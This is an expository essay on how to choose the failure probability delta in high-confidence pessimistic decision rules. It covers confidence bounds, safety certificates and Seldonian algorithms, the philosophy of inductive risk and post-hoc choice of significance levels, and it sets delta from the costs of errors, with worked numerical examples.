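# Choosing the failure probability delta in high-confidence pessimistic decision rules

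## What delta promises in a pessimistic decision rule

A pessimistic decision rule chooses among options whose true values are unknown. It gives each option a cautious score that the option's true value very probably meets or exceeds, then picks the option with the highest score. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use these rules when they must judge something new from existing records because a live trial could do damage, as with a changed insulin schedule or new control software for a radio network.

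The failure probability, δ (delta), is the largest allowed probability that a stated score is higher than the true value, given the assumptions behind the calculation. The confidence level is 1 − δ, so a δ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. Someone must choose δ before the data and a theorem can determine the score, and that choice is partly a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

### How to build a lower confidence bound

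Suppose someone has tried an option n times, independently, and each trial gave a reward between 0 and 1. The average of those rewards, μ̂, estimates the true mean μ, and luck can push the estimate too high. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of rewards on that range, limits how often luck pushes it up by ε or more:

Pr(μ̂ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the lower confidence bound:

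lower bound = μ̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The subtracted term is a penalty for uncertainty. It shrinks as trials accumulate and grows as δ gets smaller.

Option A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, an average of 0.60, and option B has succeeded in 17 of 20, an average of 0.85. The rule picks the option whose lower bound is higher.

| δ | Bound for A | Bound for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.566 | 0.610 | B |
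| 0.05 | 0.561 | 0.576 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.552 | 0.511 | A |
| 0.001 | 0.541 | 0.434 | A |

The choice switches from B to A when δ falls below about 0.034. Every row uses the same data, so raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% is enough to change the choice.

δ could change the winner here only because A and B had such different numbers of trials. If every option has the same number of trials and the same range of rewards, the penalty is the same for all of them and the rule picks the highest average whatever δ is. In that case δ matters only when the bound has to clear some fixed floor. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing control software that the buyer cannot look inside, use Hoeffding's bound with the penalty multiplied by the width of the reward range. In one simulated navigation task with mild noise, a controller that averaged 26.45 over 10,000 episodes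 received a lower bound of −273.54. Its rivals lost the same 300 points, so their order did not change. Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how tightly the rewards cluster, and a very wide range can make the bound nearly useless even with a lot of data.

### What the confidence level covers

The guarantee is that if we collected the dataset many times and recomputed the bound each time for the same option and δ, the bound would be false for at most a fraction δ of the datasets. The true mean stays the same across these repetitions, and only the dataset and the bound computed from it vary. The fraction of datasets on which the bound holds is called its coverage.

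δ is a ceiling on the error rate, and the actual rate can sit far below it. If B's true success rate were 0.5, its 20-trial bound at δ = 0.05 would be false only when 16 or more trials succeeded, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used simulation to measure how often lower bounds are false. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 from a distribution with a long upper tail and computed 95% lower bounds (δ = 0.05) by three methods, over 100,000 trials. A concentration inequality (the family to which Hoeffding's belongs) never produced a false bound. Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, had an error rate below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as samples grew. A bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test and bootstrap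 use the data more efficiently, but they rely on approximations, and on some distributions their error rate can exceed δ.

The failure probability δ describes the algorithm, which takes random data and returns a solution. It is not the probability that a particular approved option is bad. B's bound of 0.576 is either true or false, so it doesn't have a 5% chance of being false. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that any fixed solution is either safe or unsafe, so the probability that it is safe can only be 0 or 1.

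Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidates at δ = 0.05 and all of them fall below the required standard. On average, up to 50 will pass, and all of those will be bad. The probability that an approved option is bad also depends on how many bad options came up for approval, which the bound does not take into account.

### Delta and the harm-rate tolerance

People confuse δ with the harm-rate tolerance, p\*, which often appears alongside it. p\* is the highest rate of harm per use that the decision-maker will accept, whereas δ describes how often the evidence may mislead.

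The certificate that GS and colleagues compute treats δ separately from p\*, the highest acceptable failure rate. The evaluator runs the controller for N independent episodes and counts the k episodes that miss their goal or overrun a safety budget. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, then gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. The bound is the rate p at which seeing k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ. The evaluator certifies the controller only if this bound is no higher than p\*.

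On a simulated driving task with p\* = 0.05, the best controller that GS and colleagues tested failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes. They had split a total δ of 0.10 over nine noise settings, leaving about 0.011 for this one. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate was 5.10%, so the controller failed the test. If they had used the whole 0.10 on this setting, the same 460 failures would have given a bound of about 4.9% and a pass. Raising p\* to 0.06 would also have produced a pass, but it would have meant accepting up to one more failure in every hundred episodes, whereas using the larger δ would have meant accepting a greater chance that the certificate is false.

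The simplest certificate requires a run of episodes with no failures. A controller with a true failure rate of 5% has a 9.9% chance (0.95⁴⁵) of completing 45 episodes without failing, so 45 clean episodes certify p\* = 0.05 at δ = 0.10. The chance falls to 0.9% for a controller that fails 10% of the time, and to about 4 in 100,000 for one that fails 20% of the time. So δ is the chance of wrongly passing a borderline controller, and much worse controllers pass much more rarely. These probabilities assume that the episodes are independent and that test conditions match real use.

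A phrase like "99.9% safe" blurs the difference between δ and p\*. A certificate with δ = 0.001 and p\* = 0.10 is false at most one time in a thousand, but even when true it allows up to 100,000 expected harms in a million uses. If the values are swapped, the certificate is false up to one time in ten, but a true one allows only 1,000. *SMC-ES* (2026), which describes a method for synthesizing control policies, makes the same distinction with ε in place of p\*. It defines an "(ε, δ)-solution" as a policy and a minimum reward such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy breaks a safety constraint or misses that reward in at most a fraction ε of scenarios.

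Some methods instead guarantee a limit on expected loss, averaged over uses and over the datasets the procedure might have received. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds this average by a user-chosen tolerance α plus a term for how sensitive the calibration is to single data points. Such a guarantee is usually less conservative than a high-probability one, but an unlucky dataset may still yield a policy well over the limit. A high-probability guarantee limits how often a policy exceeds the limit, but does not by itself restrict by how much.

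### A penalty, a plausible set and a safety test

δ enters pessimistic rules in three ways that look different on the page. The most direct is the subtracted penalty. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present it for offline problems, in which a learner has stored records and cannot run new trials. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, they subtract √( 2 ln(4A/δ) / Nₐ ) from each option's average, where Nₐ is the number of trials of that option. A is the number of options, and it appears because all the bounds must hold at once.

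In their example, one option has a true mean of 1 and nearly all the data, and another has a true mean of 0 and a single trial. Without the penalty, the rule picks the highest average, so it chooses the worse option whenever that option's single draw exceeds the better option's average. The better option's average falls below 1 half the time, and the single draw reaches 1 at least 15% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.075 however large the dataset grows. At δ = 0.05, the penalty on the single draw is about 3.2, so an ordinary lucky draw no longer makes the rule choose the worse option.

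*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a short argument for why this works in general. When all the bounds hold, the chosen option is worth at least its own bound, which is at least as high as the best option's bound. The loss from choosing wrongly is therefore no larger than the gap between the best option's true value and its bound. This means poor data does harm only when it is about the best option.

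In larger problems, δ may determine the size of a set of plausible models. Jiang and Xie describe a version for policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The learner starts with a collection of candidate value functions, each predicting the total reward that follows from an action. For each policy, the learner keeps every candidate whose estimated inconsistency with the data is below a threshold that grows with ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner keeps the true value function for every policy, provided the original collection contained it and their other conditions hold. The learner then scores each policy by the lowest value that any remaining function assigns it. A smaller δ lets the learner keep more functions, so a policy's score can only stay the same or fall.

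This is another way to express the penalty. With a single option, the plausible set is the range of means the data have not ruled out, and its lowest value is the lower confidence bound.

The safety test is the form a user is most likely to meet. In the 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, the user chooses δ and a performance floor, often the estimated performance of the policy already in use. Their paper calls δ the "confidence level", so a confidence level of 0.05 there means a 5% failure probability. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data as a training set to pick one candidate policy, then computes a lower bound on that candidate's performance from the other four fifths. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the floor; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use. The split matters because a search that used the test data could pick a policy that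 only looks good on those data.

They ran a version that repeats this test as data come in, with δ = 0.05, on a small grid world, a standard car-control problem and a digital marketing task built from a company's data. No policy was wrongly declared safe on the grid world or marketing task, and the error rate on the car problem stayed below 0.6%. Because this version reuses earlier test data, the exact guarantee does not cover it beyond the first change of policy, so the low error rates are experimental evidence about these three tasks.

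Thomas and colleagues generalized the idea in 2017 under the name Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, g₁, g₂ and so on, each arranged so that a value above zero means trouble, and a separate δᵢ for each. The designer must then build an algorithm a that, given random data D, satisfies

Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

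A user can require 99.9% confidence about injuries and only 90% about a minor inconvenience. Each constraint holds with its own probability, so two constraints with delta = 0.05 each leave up to a 10% chance that at least one fails. A user who wants a single probability for both can write one constraint that requires both conditions to hold.

In a simulated diabetes study, the undesirable behaviour was an increase in dangerously low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment policy that caused such an increase, while a comparable standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm could improve on the starting policy with three to six months of data.

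An algorithm can meet these guarantees when data are scarce because it can abstain, meaning it approves nothing new. Abstention suits problems where an acceptable policy already exists, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not fit decisions that require a new answer. Because δ limits only the probability of harmful approvals, an algorithm that always abstains meets every δᵢ, however small, so meeting these limits doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the improvements it could have found.

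*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the test to language models tuned on human judgments of their answers. The algorithm selects a candidate model and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on its safety measure g. The theorem has the Seldonian form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies g ≤ 0. It also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in training. If people start asking the model for different things, the theorem no longer applies, even with a smaller δ.

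## Why the data cannot choose delta

In the example of options A and B, the same trials favour B at δ = 0.05 and A at δ = 0.01. More trials would tighten both bounds, but someone would still have to pick the δ to act on. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether such choices are partly moral. The argument that they are is known as the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

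### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of this argument is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Rudner means "bad" in the ordinary ethical sense. He concludes that making value judgments is part of doing science.

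Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. Those arguments are that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have human biases. A defender of value-free science can reply that the choice comes before the research and that the biases are failures to do it properly. It is harder to argue that accepting a hypothesis is not part of the scientific method.

His examples come from quality control. We would want a lot of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question to them that way.

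Rudner argued that the value judgment in statistical work lies in choosing the confidence level. Suppose each option gets 1,000 trials that either succeed or fail. A rule uses Hoeffding's bound to compute a lower bound on each option's success probability, and approves the option only if that lower bound is at least 0.55.

| δ | Penalty | Chance of approving an option whose true rate is just under 0.55 | Chance of refusing an option whose true rate is 0.60 |
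|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.7% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.01% | 71% |

Everything in the table is factual. The penalty sets the width of the bound, and the two error rates follow from the assumed true rates, so a reader can check any entry by simulation. The bound's coverage is factual in the same way. How many good and bad options will come up for approval is also a factual question, though often a hard one.

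Moving from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.01 prevents about six bad approvals for every thousand borderline bad options, but it also rejects another 21 of every hundred good ones. A hospital changing its insulin doses might accept that trade, while a company tuning its film recommendations probably wouldn't. They could agree on every number in the table and still choose different values of δ, because they disagree about how much each kind of mistake matters.

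### Jeffrey: report the probability and stop there

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists must make value judgments if they must accept hypotheses, but he denied that accepting hypotheses is their job. Suppose a test on a sample makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician who may inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet who may inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch once for everybody, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. The strictest standard doesn't help, since it is too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist tell them the probability and let each apply their own values.

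Rudner anticipated this. He wrote that determining that the probability is p is just accepting the hypothesis that it is p, so the value judgment comes back. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. Later defenders of Rudner saw an endless regress, with each probability needing another to support it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, adopt Henschen's 2021 reply that researchers in a well-run study can put fairly precise limits on the uncertainty from random error, and can stop at some reasonable point without adding another layer of probability. That seems right, because researchers do stop, and stopping doesn't commit them to a view about what anyone should do.

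Another reply, in Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists are responsible for the predictable results of being wrong. But scientists can also make their claims conditional. Uygun Tunç and Tunç cite Henschen and others for this strategy. For the two options, the claim would be "choose B if you can accept a δ above 0.034, and otherwise choose A." This is useful and leaves the value judgment to the listener. Neither reply refutes Jeffrey's position as an account of what scientists should report, although he admitted that it needs a satisfactory theory of probability and that it looks nothing like a physics textbook, which prints Maxwell's equations without a probability.

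A statistician can report the lower bound for each option as a function of δ, but somebody still has to choose δ before the clinic's software can use A or B on Monday. Reporting the whole function moves that choice from the statistician to whoever deploys the rule. This may well be an improvement, since the deployer often knows more about the stakes. If the deployer doesn't choose, the software uses a default set by a programmer who may know nothing about the clinic.

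The function also isn't quite what Jeffrey asked for, because he wanted the probability that the hypothesis is true, which δ does not give. To get that probability, someone has to supply a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the data come in. A decision-maker with a prior and a numerical value for each outcome could maximize expected value and would not need δ. The value judgments would then be in the numbers assigned to the outcomes.

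Jeffrey was suspicious of pessimistic rules in general. He called minimax, which picks the option with the smallest maximum risk, "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism" because it treats nature as an opponent. But he thought that maximum caution is sometimes wise, and said that an account of when was missing. Choosing δ raises a similar but milder problem, because a rule comes closer to guarding against the worst case as δ gets smaller.

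### Levi: believing is not acting

Isaac Levi disagreed with both men. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, and that they can do so without the kind of value judgment Rudner had in mind. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out Levi's 1960 reply, which is that a person can accept a hypothesis as true without any practical objective, so accepting it is different from choosing to act on it. Acceptance may require a minimum probability, but it doesn't follow that the investigator's own preferences determine that minimum. The scientist may commit to certain rules of inference and then need no further value judgments. Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, offered a reading of significance tests that doesn't reduce accepting a hypothesis to acting on it.

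Audi applies the distinction to Rudner's drug. "One may embrace before one is ready to trust," he writes. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic but still plan more tests and refuse to support its general use, because evidence good enough for belief can be too weak to justify the risk to patients.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç build on this by separating the question of which threshold best manages errors in an inquiry from the question of how much evidence is enough to pursue a practical goal, given what people value. The answers can differ. Policymakers sometimes act on weak evidence, but no scientist endorses a claim because policymakers acted on it. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics although they know it is strictly false. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that if practical stakes influence the answer to the first question, the evidence gets worse, and so do the policies that rely on it.

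This is a serious objection to Rudner's claim about science in general, but it doesn't help someone choosing δ for a pessimistic rule, because that choice is part of a practical decision about whether to deploy a policy. Abstaining also has practical effects, since patients stay on the old insulin schedule with whatever harm it does. Uygun Tunç and Tunç allow that a limited form of Rudner's argument may have force in policy advice, where errors have foreseeable practical consequences and waiting may be undesirable, and deployment is a clearer case than advice.

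Levi's distinction does apply to some of the research around the rule. Whether a theorem is correct, and whether a t-test's error rate stays below 5% on small samples, are questions about what to believe, so a researcher shouldn't answer them differently because the patients are children.

Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) applies the argument to an ideal scientist, a perfectly rational agent who sets the evidential threshold by how good it would be to be right and how bad it would be to be wrong. The agent gives scientific benefits a weight T and all other benefits 1 − T. The agent can set T = 1, so it isn't forced to use non-scientific values, though Dressel argues that sometimes it should. In a deployed dosing rule, T = 1 would mean choosing δ by how much the decision advances research and giving no weight to patients' health for its own sake, which very few people would defend.

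### Value judgments before delta

Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main example is rat studies of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. With a fixed experiment, a stricter significance level means fewer false alarms but more missed harms. False alarms lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while missed harms lead to weak regulation, which damages public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

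Researchers also have to decide what counts as a tumour. Pathologists evaluated the liver slides from one influential 1978 dioxin study three times, with different results each time. In the last evaluation, in 1990, seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers, while calling them all malignant will raise false alarms. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally even out such tendencies, but in this study the two higher doses had left visible liver damage that could reveal which animals had received them.

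The same thing can happen with a certificate. In the simulated driving test, the best controller had 460 failures and narrowly missed certification. If a human judge had been deciding which episodes counted as failures, reclassifying about ten of the 460 would have produced a pass at the same δ. An organization that chooses δ carefully but lets a contractor define failure has therefore settled only part of how cautious the test is.

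Uygun Tunç and Tunç worry that if social values may move a threshold, someone can keep raising the permitted error rate until almost anything passes. They argue that any limit on this would have to come from the aims of inquiry itself, and then social values would no longer determine the threshold.

Douglas argues that values may help settle how much evidence to demand but are not themselves evidence. The borderline slides show that this distinction can be hard to draw, but it is still useful for a deployed rule. A company that openly sets δ = 0.4 for a medical device has made a bad value judgment that others can see and object to, while a company that records a crash as a success has falsified the data.

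### Conventional levels

A convention such as δ = 0.05 seems to remove the need to justify a value. It comes from significance testing, in which a researcher calculates how probable results at least as extreme as the observed ones would be if a hypothesis were true. This probability is the p-value. The researcher rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a cutoff called the significance level, often written α, which plays the same role as δ.

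*Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI* traces a stricter level than 0.05 to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1885 used a cutoff of twice the "modulus," or about 2.83 standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity strays that far from its mean about 0.5% of the time. The statistician Ronald Fisher adopted 0.05 in 1926. According to *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), he meant it as a lenient screen for innovations that might improve yields. A false positive did less harm than missing something useful, because others would quickly try to repeat the result and drop it if they failed. Fisher regarded a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach the level.

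So the most famous convention began with a judgment about consequences, much as one would expect from Rudner's argument. A 1951 textbook that Rudner quotes listed 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and added that there was "nothing sacred" about them.

There are still good reasons to share a standard. Uygun Tunç and Tunç emphasize that it makes results comparable, since it is a mistake to treat a hypothesis that passes only at 0.05 as equally well supported as one that passes at 0.01. They also argue that thresholds can vary greatly between fields without being arbitrary. Particle physicists demand five standard deviations, or about one chance in 3.5 million, while psychologists accept about two. Such differences can have a factual basis, because fields differ in their typical sample sizes and in how many of the hypotheses they test are likely to be true. They think 0.05 works tolerably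 well in a field like psychology because it is strict enough for colleagues to take a result seriously and loose enough to make them want to replicate it.

For a deployed rule, though, most of these are reasons against using 0.05. Fisher's screen made sense because researchers would test a false positive again before it did much damage. When a hospital approves a dosing policy, the next test is on its patients, who may be harmed before anyone finds the error. Using a single level everywhere also gives the drug and the belt buckles the same protection, even though a mistake about the drug could do much more harm.

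Comparability is worth keeping, but it doesn't require everyone to act on the same δ. A developer can justify a δ for the decision at hand and also publish the bound at 0.05, so that a regulator can compare certificates from different companies. Deriving δ from the stakes takes more work than adopting a convention, and people will disagree about the result, but their disagreement will be about the stakes.

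### Choosing delta after seeing the result

Another advantage of a convention is that it fixes δ before anyone sees the data. Uygun Tunç and Tunç describe a darts player who hits six bullseyes in ten throws and then defines a sharpshooter as someone who hits six out of ten. An evaluator who chose δ after seeing the data could likewise set it to fit the result.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a common habit of reporting the strictest of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that a result passes. The usual guarantee holds only for a level fixed beforehand. Suppose an option falls just short of the required standard and the test is exact, so that the option wrongly passes at each level δ with probability δ. An evaluator who tries 0.001, then 0.01, then 0.05 will approve it 5% of the time. Some of those approvals will be reported at δ = 0.001, even though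 the procedure had a 5% chance of approving the option.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a way to measure the damage. Take 1/δ when the evaluator wrongly approves at level δ and 0 otherwise, then average over all the datasets that might have turned up. With a fixed level, the average is at most δ × 1/δ = 1. For the evaluator who tries three levels it is

0.001/0.001 + 0.009/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 = 2.7

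If the evaluator always reports the exact p-value as the level, the average is infinite. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) uses an older name for this fault, "roving alphas," and cites work documenting it in management science, medicine and psychology.

Jeffrey's solution is therefore safe only if the deployer writes down a δ, and the reasons for it, before seeing the bounds. A deployer who receives the bound at every δ can otherwise look for a value that favours the option they already wanted. A manager who prefers B, for example, can choose 0.05 and defend it as a conventional value. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) describes the same problem for confidence intervals, where someone who recomputes an interval at a new level on the same data loses the original guarantee.

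Some methods allow the evaluator to choose δ after seeing the data. They use an e-value, a non-negative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here that hypothesis is that the option is unacceptable. The evaluator approves at level δ only if the e-value is at least 1/δ. When the evaluator approves, 1/δ is therefore no larger than the e-value, so the average described above can't exceed 1, however the evaluator picked δ. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that a p-value has this stronger guarantee exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value.

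The certificate based on 45 clean episodes already provides an e-value. A borderline controller has a 0.0994 chance of a clean run, so an evaluator can score a clean run as 1/0.0994 ≈ 10.06 and any run with a failure as zero. Another version multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95 for each clean episode and by 0.01/0.05 for each failure, so one failure lowers the score without making it zero. With one failure, this version needs 96 episodes to reach 10, while an ordinary test that allows one failure and fixes δ at 0.10 in advance needs 77. Being able to choose δ later therefore takes 19 more episodes.

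The guarantee also differs in that it limits an average in which a false approval counts for more when the stated δ is small, and doesn't cap the probability of a false approval at the δ the evaluator finally picks. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* presents the two kinds of guarantee as complementary, each with benefits and drawbacks.

Choosing δ later is most useful when the stakes change after the test. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) discusses people who consider new actions, with new losses, after a study is published. For example, a buyer might test a controller for an empty warehouse and then want to run it near people. With an e-value of 10.06 from the clean run, the buyer can act on any δ down to 0.0994 without a new test. The buyer must still decide whether a δ of about 0.10 is low enough around people.

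## Setting delta from the stakes

Whether a δ of 0.10 is low enough around people depends on how much harm a false certificate could do and what the buyer would lose by rejecting a good controller. A buyer who can estimate both, along with the probability that a controller offered for testing is bad, can calculate the best δ. A buyer who doesn't know that probability may still know roughly how much harm a failure would do, and can weigh that against the size of the margin. When experts disagree about the probabilities themselves, the buyer lacks the inputs for either calculation. For that case, philosophers have proposed tying the required level of confidence directly to the importance of the decision.

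### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose that approving a bad option costs C, refusing a good one costs B, and a fraction π of the options that come up for approval are bad. The test approves a bad option with probability δ and refuses a good one with probability β(δ), which rises as δ falls. The expected cost of mistakes per option is

πδC + (1 − π)β(δ)B

The simplest case has only two kinds of option. Each option gets a score, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for a bad option and d for a good one, and the evaluator approves any option that scores above a cutoff z. Raising the cutoff a little prevents some bad approvals and causes some wrong refusals. At the best cutoff these two effects on the cost cancel out, which happens at

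z = d/2 + ln( πC / ((1 − π)B) ) / d

The best δ is the chance that a bad option scores above this z. The separation d grows with the square root of the number of trials. For options with success rates of 0.55 and 0.60, d = 3 takes about 900 trials. With d = 3 and half of all options bad, the results are:

| C/B | Cutoff z | Best δ | Good options refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.067 | 7% |
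| 10 | 2.27 | 0.012 | 23% |
| 100 | 3.04 | 0.0012 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.00007 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.11 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.9% |

Testing at a conventional level such as δ = 0.05 can be worse than refusing every option without a test. When a bad approval is 100 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, testing at 0.05 has an expected loss of about 2.5B per option, compared with 0.5B for refusing everything. The best δ reduces the expected loss to 0.32B.

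In the last row, even the best test is hardly better than refusing everything, because 900 trials can't provide enough evidence to justify a risk that large. Four times as many trials would double d to 6. The best δ would then be about 6 × 10⁻⁸, more than a hundred times larger than with 900 trials, and the test would refuse only 24% of good options. The best δ rises because, with more data, a less extreme score is enough to justify the risk. When the two errors are equally bad, the same extra data lower the best δ from 0.067 to 0.0013.

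The choice of δ also depends on the prior. With C/B = 100 and d = 3 again, an evaluator who thinks that 10% of options are bad should choose a δ of about 0.011. An evaluator with the same preferences who thinks that 90% are bad should choose about 0.00008.

The choice of δ is only partly a value judgment. Rudner was right that the evidence can't settle how much evidence is enough, but the best δ depends on the prior and the amount of data as well as on values, so you can't tell how cautious an organization is from its δ alone.

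We can work backwards from a δ to the relative harms that would justify it. If half of all options are bad and d = 3, then 0.05 is the best δ only if a bad approval is about 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. With about 2,500 trials, d rises to 5, and 0.05 is the best δ only if a wrong refusal is 72 times as harmful as a bad approval. A hospital that keeps δ at 0.05 for insulin doses as its records accumulate is therefore acting as if wrong refusals were much more harmful than bad approvals, which few hospitals would say is true.

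### Where the costs and the prior come from

The idea of minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates is more than 60 years old. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, credits it to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley and says that drug developers made no use of it until recently. He gives the cutoff formula in slightly different notation and applies it to a trial of a drug for restless legs, with 64 patients in each group. If a false positive is given three times the weight of a false negative, the best δ is 0.036, and the trial would miss 15% of drugs that work as well as hoped. The usual level for such a trial, 0.025, is close enough to the best value that using it would raise the weighted error by only about 3%.

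The best level is much more sensitive to the assumptions about good and bad drugs. The simple formula treats every bad drug as equal to a placebo and every good drug as four points better on the symptom scale. Grieve also tries a version in which the true effect varies widely, with an average of four points and a standard deviation of eight. Most of the bad drugs are then so much worse than a placebo that they would hardly ever pass, and the best level rises to 0.275 with the same trial and cost ratio. This version treats approving a slightly harmful drug as just as bad as approving a very harmful one, so a regulator who worries mainly about the worst drugs should not adopt 0.275 unchanged.

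Finding the cost ratio is harder than using it. In a one-sentence section on how to determine it, Grieve notes only that a referee raised the issue.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used a study of how much harm each disease does in the United States to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, they calculated a best threshold of 27.9%, rather than the standard 2.5%. Dying patients with no other treatment lose relatively little by taking a drug that doesn't work, but they may lose years of life if the regulator rejects one that does. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that 2.5% was too lenient.

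These results are only as reliable as the cost estimates. As *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) describes, researchers are told that they need good information about costs and base rates to find the best level, but they seldom have either. The best level also varies widely across plausible scenarios, so defaulting to 0.05 isn't safe. The paper cites the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's suggestion that other stakeholders may be better placed than researchers to set the costs.

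An organization with only a rough idea of the cost ratio can use a range. If C/B is between 10 and 1,000, the table gives a δ between 0.012 and 0.00007. An option that passes at 0.00007 would pass for every ratio in the range, and one that fails at 0.012 would fail for every ratio. People need to debate the ratio only if the option passes at 0.012 but fails at 0.00007.

Planners should also do the calculation before the trial. *On the effect of flexible adjustment of the p value significance threshold* gives an example with two simulated trials of the same anaemia drug. Both used a prior of 0.5 and treated a false positive as four times as serious as a false negative. The best threshold was 0.033 for the first trial and 0.025 for the second, because the calculation used each trial's own results. The second trial's p-value of 0.043 missed both thresholds, but a p-value of 0.03 would have met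 only the first. A planner who estimates d in advance gets a single threshold and avoids choosing δ after seeing the data.

Particle physicists face the same question about their five-standard-deviation rule. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) says that a decision to announce a discovery requires, besides the data, a prior belief and the costs of a false claim and a missed discovery. It calls a single level for every case "without foundation."

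### Approving on the weight of the evidence

The cutoff formula is a special case of a rule that works for any kind of data. The evaluator divides the probability of the results if the option is good by their probability if it is bad, and approves the option if this ratio is at least πC/((1 − π)B).

Suppose a buyer is deciding whether to approve a warehouse controller that has completed 45 episodes without failing. If a good controller fails in 1% of episodes and a bad one in 5%, a good controller has a 64% chance of such a clean run and a bad one has a 9.9% chance, a ratio of 6.4. If half of all controllers are bad, the clean run justifies approval only when approving a bad controller is at most 6.4 times as harmful as refusing a good one. That may well be true in an empty warehouse, where a failure means a dented shelf, but it's very unlikely to be true around people.

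The rule does not include δ, but calculating the δ it produces is still useful because people who reject the evaluator's prior can then see how often the procedure would approve a bad option.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to releasing AI models after testers have tried to provoke harmful outputs. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, then release requires results at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives a harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, 915 prompts with no harmful output are enough. If both rates are a tenth as high, the number rises to 9,204, and if they are a hundredth as high, to 92,097. Kaur points out that 915 prompts is well within reach of current practice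 and 92,097 is not.

A clean run is improbable even for an acceptable model. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 915 prompts. A developer who required a clean run of that length would set δ at about 0.0001 and reject 99% of acceptable models. It would be better to use more prompts and allow some failures. A test that allows up to 15 harmful outputs in 3,000 prompts still meets the 100-to-1 evidence requirement, and it passes about 57% of acceptable models and 0.2% of unsafe ones.

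### Weighing the margin against a failure

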